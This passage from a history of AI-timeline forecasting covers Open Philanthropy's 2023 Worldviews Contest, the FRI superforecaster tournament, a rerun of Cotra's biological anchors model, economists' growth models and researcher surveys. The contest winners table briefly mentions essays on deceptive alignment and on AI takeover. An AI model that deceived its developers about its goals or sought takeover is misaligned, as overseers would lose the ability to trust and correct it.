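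The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) disclosed in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that effective altruists had strong and unusual views about AI, and that a scientific prize would normally have at most one or two judges from the foundation paying for it. Others replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to improve its own thinking and could best judge what had improved it. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds informative may differ from those that really are informative.

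Schukraft shared some of this worry. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff, and feared the judges might miss a good point from someone who wrote and reasoned differently. He had considered outside judges but decided they would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners:

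| Essay | Author | Prize | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI and the EMH* | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is unlikely to deceive its developers about its goals |
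| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Estimates of risk from comparable cases |
| *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Bates | $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty lowers the estimated risk |

Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded FRI's 2022 tournament, but it later gave FRI a separate $75,000 for it. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

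### Did the prizes favour later dates?

Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk, and he was largely right about which way the winning entries leaned. None of their titles indicates an argument for earlier AI or higher risk, and Schukraft himself described the winners as more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was.

But the contest provides much less evidence about dates than about risk. Only *AGI and the EMH* was mainly about when AI would arrive, and it won $50,000 of the $225,000. It argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, they would save less and interest rates would be higher. Barnett objected that people might save more if they expected longer lives or very profitable investments, which would lower rates. Several other readers said that investors had not been thinking about AGI, so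 interest rates contained almost no information about it.

The winners may all have been sceptical because most of the entries were. If the entries had been evenly split and the judges had ignored which side each one took, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been 1 in 64. If 80% of the entries were sceptical, the chance would have been about 1 in 4. Schukraft didn't publish the split. At least one entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, took the other side and argued that biological anchors should give shorter timelines. The judges passed over it, along with an essay by Ted Sanders, who argued that AI companies' spending and hiring implied that transformative AI was not coming soon.

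The contest's purpose probably mattered too. Schukraft said that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their worldview, so the sceptics' wins were unsurprising. An argument for a 90% chance of AGI by 2043 would also have challenged judges whose highest estimate was about 45%. But Open Philanthropy had asked for novel considerations, and its staff had been hearing arguments for earlier dates from Kokotajlo and their own advisers for years. A good sceptical essay was therefore more likely to contain something they hadn't heard.

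Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy wanted to look daring while rewarding only criticism it found comfortable. The list of winners can't rule this out, since he and Schukraft would both expect sceptics to win. But the list does count against the idea that Open Philanthropy paid only for work that predicted early dates. The prizes came too late to influence Cotra's report or Davidson's takeoff model, which was already public when the 2023 contest opened.

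Schukraft said that the winning essays, taken together, had not changed the judges' views much, and that the judges didn't endorse every argument in them. Zach Stein-Perlman thought some of the essays had serious flaws and worried that they would influence other people more than they had influenced the judges. He expected readers to trust Open Philanthropy's choices because of its high status, and to put the essays on reading lists.

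## Superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022–2026

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI, ran from June to October 2022. FRI asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and paid them to persuade each other. Several questions were about when powerful AI would arrive and how much developers would spend on training it, so the answers offer an outside comparison for Cotra's forecast.

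### Who took part

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament, Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Open Philanthropy later gave $75,000 for the tournament, and made its first large grant to FRI only after the forecasts had closed.

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts specialised in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

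Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. According to a passage from the tournament report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is a weak tie, but the difference makes the superforecasters the better sample of outside opinion.

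The experts were also more likely to quit. Another commenter there says 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, who were used to tournaments. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more willing to believe in a catastrophe this century. Nobody had tested this, but it is another way people with unusual views could end up supplying the forecasts.

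### How FRI rewarded good arguments

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined an online team of only superforecasters or only experts. As the economist Matt Clancy explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The merged teams debated again, and each member submitted new forecasts. Teams wrote summaries of their arguments, and FRI gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

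FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions because it couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. This method rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. If the others are trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their forecasts may be to look for it too. But when a group shares a mistake, the method also rewards its members for making that mistake.

### The forecasts

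These are the groups' median answers:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year "advanced AI" arrives | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (later survey) | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |

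Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and five answered the questions about Bostrom. Experts gave a 20% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe from any cause would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6% chance that humanity would be extinct by then. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to catch it out
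- answer questions across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems like those in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play

A system could manage all of this without transforming the economy, so the superforecasters gave a later date for an easier target than Cotra's.

The last two rows come from a survey that FRI ran after the tournament, without teams or prizes. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra's threshold was higher but referred to hypothetical growth, whereas the survey required the growth to happen.

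The superforecasters' answers were not entirely consistent. In the same survey, they gave a 3% chance that output would grow this fast by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for 2070. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

Whether they supported Karnofsky's 10% by 2036 therefore depends on which question we use. A straight line between their 2030 and 2050 answers about Bostrom gives about 7% by 2036, a little below his minimum. But people who put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75% must have thought it far less likely by 2036.

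Other skilled forecasters disagreed with them. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team that included the sceptical Sempere, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, defining it as AI that could pass a demanding Turing test. ChatGPT had come out since the tournament closed, and Bostrom might not call such a system AGI, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 31% and 1%.

### Four months of debate

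Before the debates, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger said other events during those months might explain the change, and that the two groups hadn't converged much overall.

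Answers about such small probabilities also depend on how the question is presented. Members of the public surveyed by FRI gave AI extinction a 2% chance, but their median answer fell to one in 30 million after they saw the known probabilities of several rare events. As of 2024, FRI hadn't repeated this experiment with experts or superforecasters. Forecasts of dates are probably less sensitive to presentation, since most of them involve much larger probabilities.

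The spread of the superforecasters' median years for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two of them could have caused that growth. The superforecasters' closer agreement may reflect good arguments, but they had discussed the forecasts for months, so their roughly 30 forecasts can't count as 30 independent ones.

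They also knew the models they were implicitly judging, and teams cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts among their arguments for earlier dates. Karger remembered an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. He saw other people change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

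Several participants blamed the format. They had argued through written comments with teammates they knew only by username, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute allowed more time in its next project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and the two groups barely converged despite the extra time.

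The two groups did agree that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, so someone's estimate of the danger is a poor guide to their timeline. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. If this is right, prior views influence long-range forecasts even when forecasters have money at stake and must respond to opponents. The paper was about risk, but forecasts of dates decades away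 can't be checked soon either. The same explanation could apply to sceptics, whose low long-run estimates were equally hard to check.

### Biological anchors with outsiders' inputs

Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Cotra's model closely enough to rerun it. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced Cotra's values with the superforecasters' median forecasts:

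| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the training requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

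The results below also include the superforecasters' most aggressive and most conservative plausible values. The 2036 values are linearly interpolated from the 2030 and 2050 figures.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 19% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 8% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 14% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
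| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 3% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Hadshar's other post gives the rerun's median as about 2080, but 2090 fits the model's probabilities better. Those were 35% by 2070 and about 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2088.

With outsiders' inputs, Cotra's model gives a date for transformative AI 40 years later than her original, and a probability of it arriving by 2036 slightly below the 10% on which Open Philanthropy had based a priority. Only the inputs for hardware, spending and algorithms changed. The rerun keeps Cotra's anchors and weights because the tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI would need.

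Assumptions about spending made the biggest difference. Cotra's allow hundreds of billions of dollars for one training run by 2050, while a cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million by then. Many superforecasters had started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest amount. Their teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, that technology companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of data would keep models small.

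Cotra had instead asked what a company could afford if it had a chance to build a transformative model. The largest companies had $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow much more, so she thought one might spend $100 billion on a training run by 2040. This input did depend on an expectation about AI, since a forecaster who doubted that AI would become so valuable had little reason to assume such spending. But the superforecasters' approach also depended on an expectation, that spending over the next few decades would look much like spending over the last few years.

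The other comparisons are rougher. FRI asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for discounts for big companies, which explains most of the difference in FLOP per dollar. Some forecasters relied on old data and unknowingly predicted that future chips would cost more than current ones. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question was about image recognition, where she also expected faster progress. Slowing their rate to account for this hardly changed the results.

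The experts' median inputs to Cotra's model gave similar results to the superforecasters'. So the experts, who had more ties to effective altruism, didn't get an early date from the model by supplying much more optimistic trends. However, their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050, higher than Cotra's own figure.

The larger disagreement was probably about the parts of the model that Hadshar left unchanged. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives a probability of about 59% by 2070 with Cotra's inputs and 35% with the superforecasters' inputs. But when FRI asked the superforecasters directly about transformative AI by 2070, they said 3.75%. Some of the gap between 35% and 3.75% comes from the definition, since the model calculates only the date when developers can afford the computation. The rest suggests that the superforecasters didn't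 accept Cotra's training requirements, or didn't expect the resulting AI to affect the economy as much.

### A spending forecast that failed within a year

In the 2025 argument over Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy, one commenter cited the spending forecasts in Cotra's defense. The commenter said the superforecasters had predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion in 2025. Hadshar confirms the $35 million and $1 billion figures, and the 8.4-year doubling time implies the 2050 figure. The 2030 figure is plausible because it lies between the superforecasters' figures for 2024 and 2050.

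By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run so far had passed the superforecasters' $35 million, though it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. The superforecasters' prediction was for 2024, a year earlier than Cotra's, and they made it two years after her report, but it was wrong within months. In 2022, after technology companies lost much of their market value, Cotra became slightly less confident that a billion-dollar run would happen by 2025.

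Yudkowsky speculated that Open Philanthropy might have let forecasters know that, if they disagreed with it, it preferred later dates and lower risk. A commenter thought a simpler explanation was that the wider world, including superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. Yudkowsky offered no direct evidence of such a signal, and superforecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy could more easily have moved toward its published forecasts.

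### How accurate the forecasts were by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
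| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four came from the same improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

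Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all the questions that had answers. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters tended to expect slow change, which helped their forecasts on carbon capture but hurt their forecasts on AI.

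Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This gives some support to models like Cotra's and Epoch AI's, which extend measured trends, although most of the 38 questions covered only two or three years and many were about things that change slowly.

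These results don't settle who is right about 2050 or 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Karger had warned in 2024 that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its start, so people with very different expectations for the century may make similar forecasts for the next two years. In the project with 22 participants, even the best question about events before 2030 would close only about one percentage point of the gap on average.

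Errors about benchmarks also don't translate directly into errors about dates. Someone could have expected an AI system to win a mathematics medal in 2025 and still think, as Erdil did, that AI would take decades longer to do ordinary jobs. But the results weaken the case for using the superforecasters' date of 2060 as a neutral correction to dates from inside the community, because adjusting toward the superforecasters would have made forecasts worse on the AI questions with known answers.

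### The LEAP panel

In November 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and planned to survey them about once a month. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

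The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. For experts, a 50% chance by 2050 multiplied by the 80% gives about 40%, so their median without the assumption is some years after 2050.

The change in the superforecasters' forecasts since 2022 is still striking. In 2022 they gave 2060 for a system that could pass four tests, and by 2026 they gave a conditional date of 2047 for one that could outperform skilled professionals. Their date was also no longer later than the experts'. The two surveys asked different questions and may not have included the same people, so nobody can measure the change exactly.

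By 2026, forecasters whom FRI had chosen for their forecasting records gave a date close to 2050, the date Cotra had published six years earlier. They had seen much more evidence than she had, and had had years to consider her community's arguments. Karnofsky's median had meanwhile moved to about 2031, so much of the difference between the community and outside forecasters remained.

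## Growth models and forecasts made outside effective altruism, 2015–2026

The superforecasters had read about Cotra's report and spent months arguing with people who found it convincing. Several economists used their own methods, mostly asking how AI would affect economic growth. The economists' work is a better test of whether the community's expectations explain its dates, though few of them give a date.

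### Nordhaus's search for early signs

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his models of climate change, began circulating a paper in 2015 on whether the US economy was heading for a singularity. In the revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defines this as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also implies growth of 20–30%, so we can compare his dates with hers fairly directly. His target is somewhat harder to meet, because the growth has to actually happen.

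Whether faster computers produce this kind of growth depends on how easily producers can use information in place of the labour, energy and materials that production also needs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and computing gradually comes to dominate the economy. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and even very fast progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to growth.

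Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth explodes after about 70 years, and it passes 20% when the owners of capital receive 80% of all income. He then looked for six signs of this process in US data, most of which ended in 2014 or earlier:

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
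| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | About 1, and too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
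| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Weakly positive |
| Official statistics are hiding a productivity boom | No broad acceleration in the industries that use computers | Negative |

He extended the two positive trends to get dates. In his text, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, but in his summary table it would take 100 years from the time of writing. Information capital would need more than a century.

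Nordhaus could have projected a much later date for the singularity by using the trend since 1990. Capital's share had risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year over that period, and at that rate it would take some 200 years to climb from 40% to 80%. He used the faster trend since 2000, so he doesn't seem to have chosen inputs to make the singularity look distant.

Nordhaus's method can detect a change only after it has reached the national accounts. If AI became able to replace most workers within a few years, capital's share might stay near 40% until shortly beforehand, and a straight line fitted to the earlier data would not predict the change. Nordhaus also compared computers with the brain, which he put at up to 10¹⁸ operations a second. He said supercomputers would reach this speed by 2017, though the growth rate he quoted implies about 2020. Unlike Moravec, he didn't base his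 forecast on this comparison.

Nordhaus published the final version in an economics journal in 2021. By then, people on the Effective Altruism Forum were discussing it in *Are we approaching the singularity*. Two commenters took the paper seriously but did not adopt its date. One said that, relying only on economic arguments of this kind, they would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% but still see a meaningful chance of one soon. The other thought Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a more opinionated model than Roodman's, which draws on thousands of years of history.

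### Why a few slow tasks can hold back growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out what happens as machines take over more tasks. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that when farmers became more productive, food got cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy, while the share of services that were hard to speed up grew. Growth therefore comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

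Their equation for output is:

Y = A × [α(K/α)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (here, machines), L is labour, and A is the general level of technology. Machines do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and the slowest tasks limit total output.

As an invented example, suppose that ρ is −1, A is 1, K and L are both 50, and machines do half the tasks. Output is then 100. The table shows what happens with more machines and more automation, but the same workers:

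| Share of tasks that machines do | Output with 100 times as many machines | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 198 | 200 |
| 90% | About 2,760 | 5,000 |
| 99% | About 5,050 | 500,000 |

As long as people still do half the tasks, even unlimited machines can only double output. Automating more tasks raises this limit greatly, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, but a limit remains until machines do every task.

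Steady progress towards full automation may not make growth accelerate. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and nothing else improves. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of income.

Growth in the model does explode if machines can do every task. Once they do all production, the growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves. Once they do all research, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in Roodman's model.

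If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can explode with much less automation. The condition is that γ exceeds 1 in this formula:

γ = σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ)

Here β is the share of research tasks that machines do, σ is how strongly new ideas raise output, and φ is how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. Suppose σ is 1, φ is 0.5, and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research. If that share is one-quarter, γ is about 0.67 and growth doesn't explode. Growth explodes only if the share is above one-third. At one-half, γ is 2.

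The answer therefore changes from "every task" to "a third of tasks" when the elasticity rises from just below 1 to exactly 1. Nordhaus could not distinguish the elasticity between capital and labour from 1 in the US data. Aghion and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the elasticity between tasks, but his result suggests that the question is hard to settle with historical statistics.

Economists were still modeling AI's effect on growth in 2026. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI automates both production and research, but the tasks left to people slow growth down. It also describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

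### From 0.66% to full automation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, asked about a much shorter period in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output people get from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. He combined four figures:

- AI could help with about 19.9% of the work in the US economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work.
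- AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%.
- Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that were easy for it to learn.

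In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that growing computing power lets machines do ever more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, people may always have work, and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. They consider scenarios where this takes 20 years or only five, but they choose those periods themselves.

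The two papers make different assumptions about how much work AI takes over. Acemoglu holds the share at 4.6% for ten years, while Korinek and Suh let it reach 100%. This is only part of the difference between the papers, because putting 100% into Acemoglu's calculation would still raise productivity by only 14.4% over the decade, or about 1.4% a year. That figure is just an illustration, since his method is meant for small changes.

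The rest comes from what AI does within each task. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments in which people did the same work faster with AI's help. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines do the task alone, so an investor can expand production by buying more machines without hiring anyone. In Nordhaus's example of the difference, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes the output per pilot infinite.

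Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years of AI that resembles the systems in those early experiments, so it provides little evidence about whether AI will become transformative by 2050. Someone who expects AI to replace whole occupations soon would reject the 4.6% and the 27% as inputs.

### How slowly people adopt new technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticised extinction forecasts, expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the time people and organisations need to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

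Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the period after AI becomes capable, which biological anchors and Davidson's main simulations leave out. Someone could accept either model's date for the technology and still agree with them that its effects on growth would take decades longer.

The comparison with electricity is weaker if AI can do the work needed to adopt it. An AI system that does everything a manager or engineer does might quickly reorganise a factory, which electric motors could not do. Safety rules, customers' habits and the need to build physical things would still slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will overcome these limits suddenly, but they base this on how earlier technologies spread and don't calculate a date.

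### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for a forecast in financial markets. Their prize-winning essay, *AGI and the EMH*, uses a standard relationship between interest rates and growth:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, δ is how much people prefer to have things now rather than later, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and θ is how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich, g would be higher. If they expected it to kill everyone, the effect would be the same as a higher δ.

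A hypothetical example shows what the test can and can't detect. Suppose δ is 1%, θ is 1, and everyone expects growth of 2% a year, so a 30-year bond pays 3%. If investors became certain that AI would raise growth to 25% after 20 years, the bond would have to pay about 10.7%. It would pay about 5% if they thought the chance of this was 50%, and about 3.3% if they thought it was 10%.

These figures rise slowly at first because investors mostly value the bond for the case where AI doesn't make them rich and they still need the money. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain. But it is hard to tell from them whether investors put the chance at 1% or at 10%, the level that mattered to Open Philanthropy in 2016. A change of 0.3 percentage points could easily come from central banks or government borrowing.

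### Researchers' dates move closer

AI Impacts published the fourth of its surveys of AI researchers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For machines able to do every occupation, the date was 2098. Both dates have moved much closer since the first survey:

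| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The researchers answered in December 2024, so the results were 21 months old when they were published. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The 2016 survey drew on only two conferences, so some of the change since then could come from asking different people.

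Even so, the field's forecast for when AI could do every task had nearly reached the date Cotra adopted in 2022. At 18 years away, it was also close to meeting the strong definition of short timelines. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and it brought researchers closer to what many people at Open Philanthropy already thought. The shift would make sense if the community had interpreted the evidence correctly before the field did. It could also mean that the field had overreacted to one impressive product, though the dates moved closer again in the next survey.

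The date for occupations, 2098, remains the best reason for caution. Anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 is choosing the half of the survey that agrees with them. Portfolio says the organisers don't know why the gap between the two dates is so large.

Cybernews, a technology news site, ran a smaller, more recent poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so about two-thirds thought it was already here or would arrive within five years. But about 52% thought that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier than beating people at everything. The poll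 is weak evidence about the field as a whole because it had so few respondents and there are no details on how Cybernews found them.

### Which of these works produce a date

Only some of these works can disagree with Cotra about when transformative AI will arrive. The others start from a date or don't use one:

| Work | Date | Where the date comes from | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
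| Nordhaus | About 2100 or later | Extending economic trends | None apparent; he cites Bostrom and Hanson |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | None | The speed of automation is an input | Slight; they cite Yudkowsky, and thank Phil Trammell, an economist from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, for corrections |
| Acemoglu | None | He fixes the period at ten years | None apparent |
| Korinek and Suh | 5 or 20 years away | The scenario assumes it | Korinek advised Davidson and has worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the Future of Humanity Institute |
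| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades for the economic effects | Comparison with earlier technologies | None apparent; they are critics of its forecasts |
| Chow, Halperin and Mazlish | Not within 30 years | Interest rates | They published on its forum and won $50,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts' fourth survey | 2042 or 2098 | Researchers' opinions | The organisers belong to the community, but most respondents probably don't |
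| Cybernews poll | Within five years, for about two-thirds | Researchers' opinions | None apparent |

The only date from an outsider's economic model is Nordhaus's, which is about 50 years later than Cotra's. But he used data from before large language models, and his method would miss a sudden change. The opinion polls aren't based on a model, so they can't show which assumption accounts for a difference between forecasts.

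A paper that assumes when AI will arrive is not independent support for that date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what happens to growth and human survival once transformative AI arrives. It cites "a growing consensus" that this is approaching fast, and assumes that investors will supply enough energy and hardware to keep progress from slowing. It also cites Davidson's report on explosive growth, so counting it as an economists' forecast of early AI would mean counting some of the community's own work twice.

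Economists have also influenced the effective altruism community. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) cites Korinek and Suh, and in both GATE and Davidson's takeoff model, machines gradually take over tasks while the remaining human work limits growth. Economists had developed these ideas for their own reasons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses Nordhaus's estimate of a century alongside Davidson's model, as evidence that the economics literature supports a wide range of views.

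None of these outsiders, however, estimated the training requirement, which is the number of FLOP developers would need to train a transformative model. In 2026, a reader who wanted a second opinion on Cotra's figures still had to get one from people who had worked with her report, such as Davidson, Kokotajlo or Barnett.

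## Forecasters' ties to AI companies, 2016–2026

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and Barnett co-founded a start-up that makes training environments for AI developers. Others who built or used the timeline models have ties to AI companies through jobs, shares, contracts or family. Much of the public information about these ties comes from their own disclosures.

### A grant, a board seat and a shared house

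In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread over three years. The grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy received no shares because OpenAI was then a non-profit.

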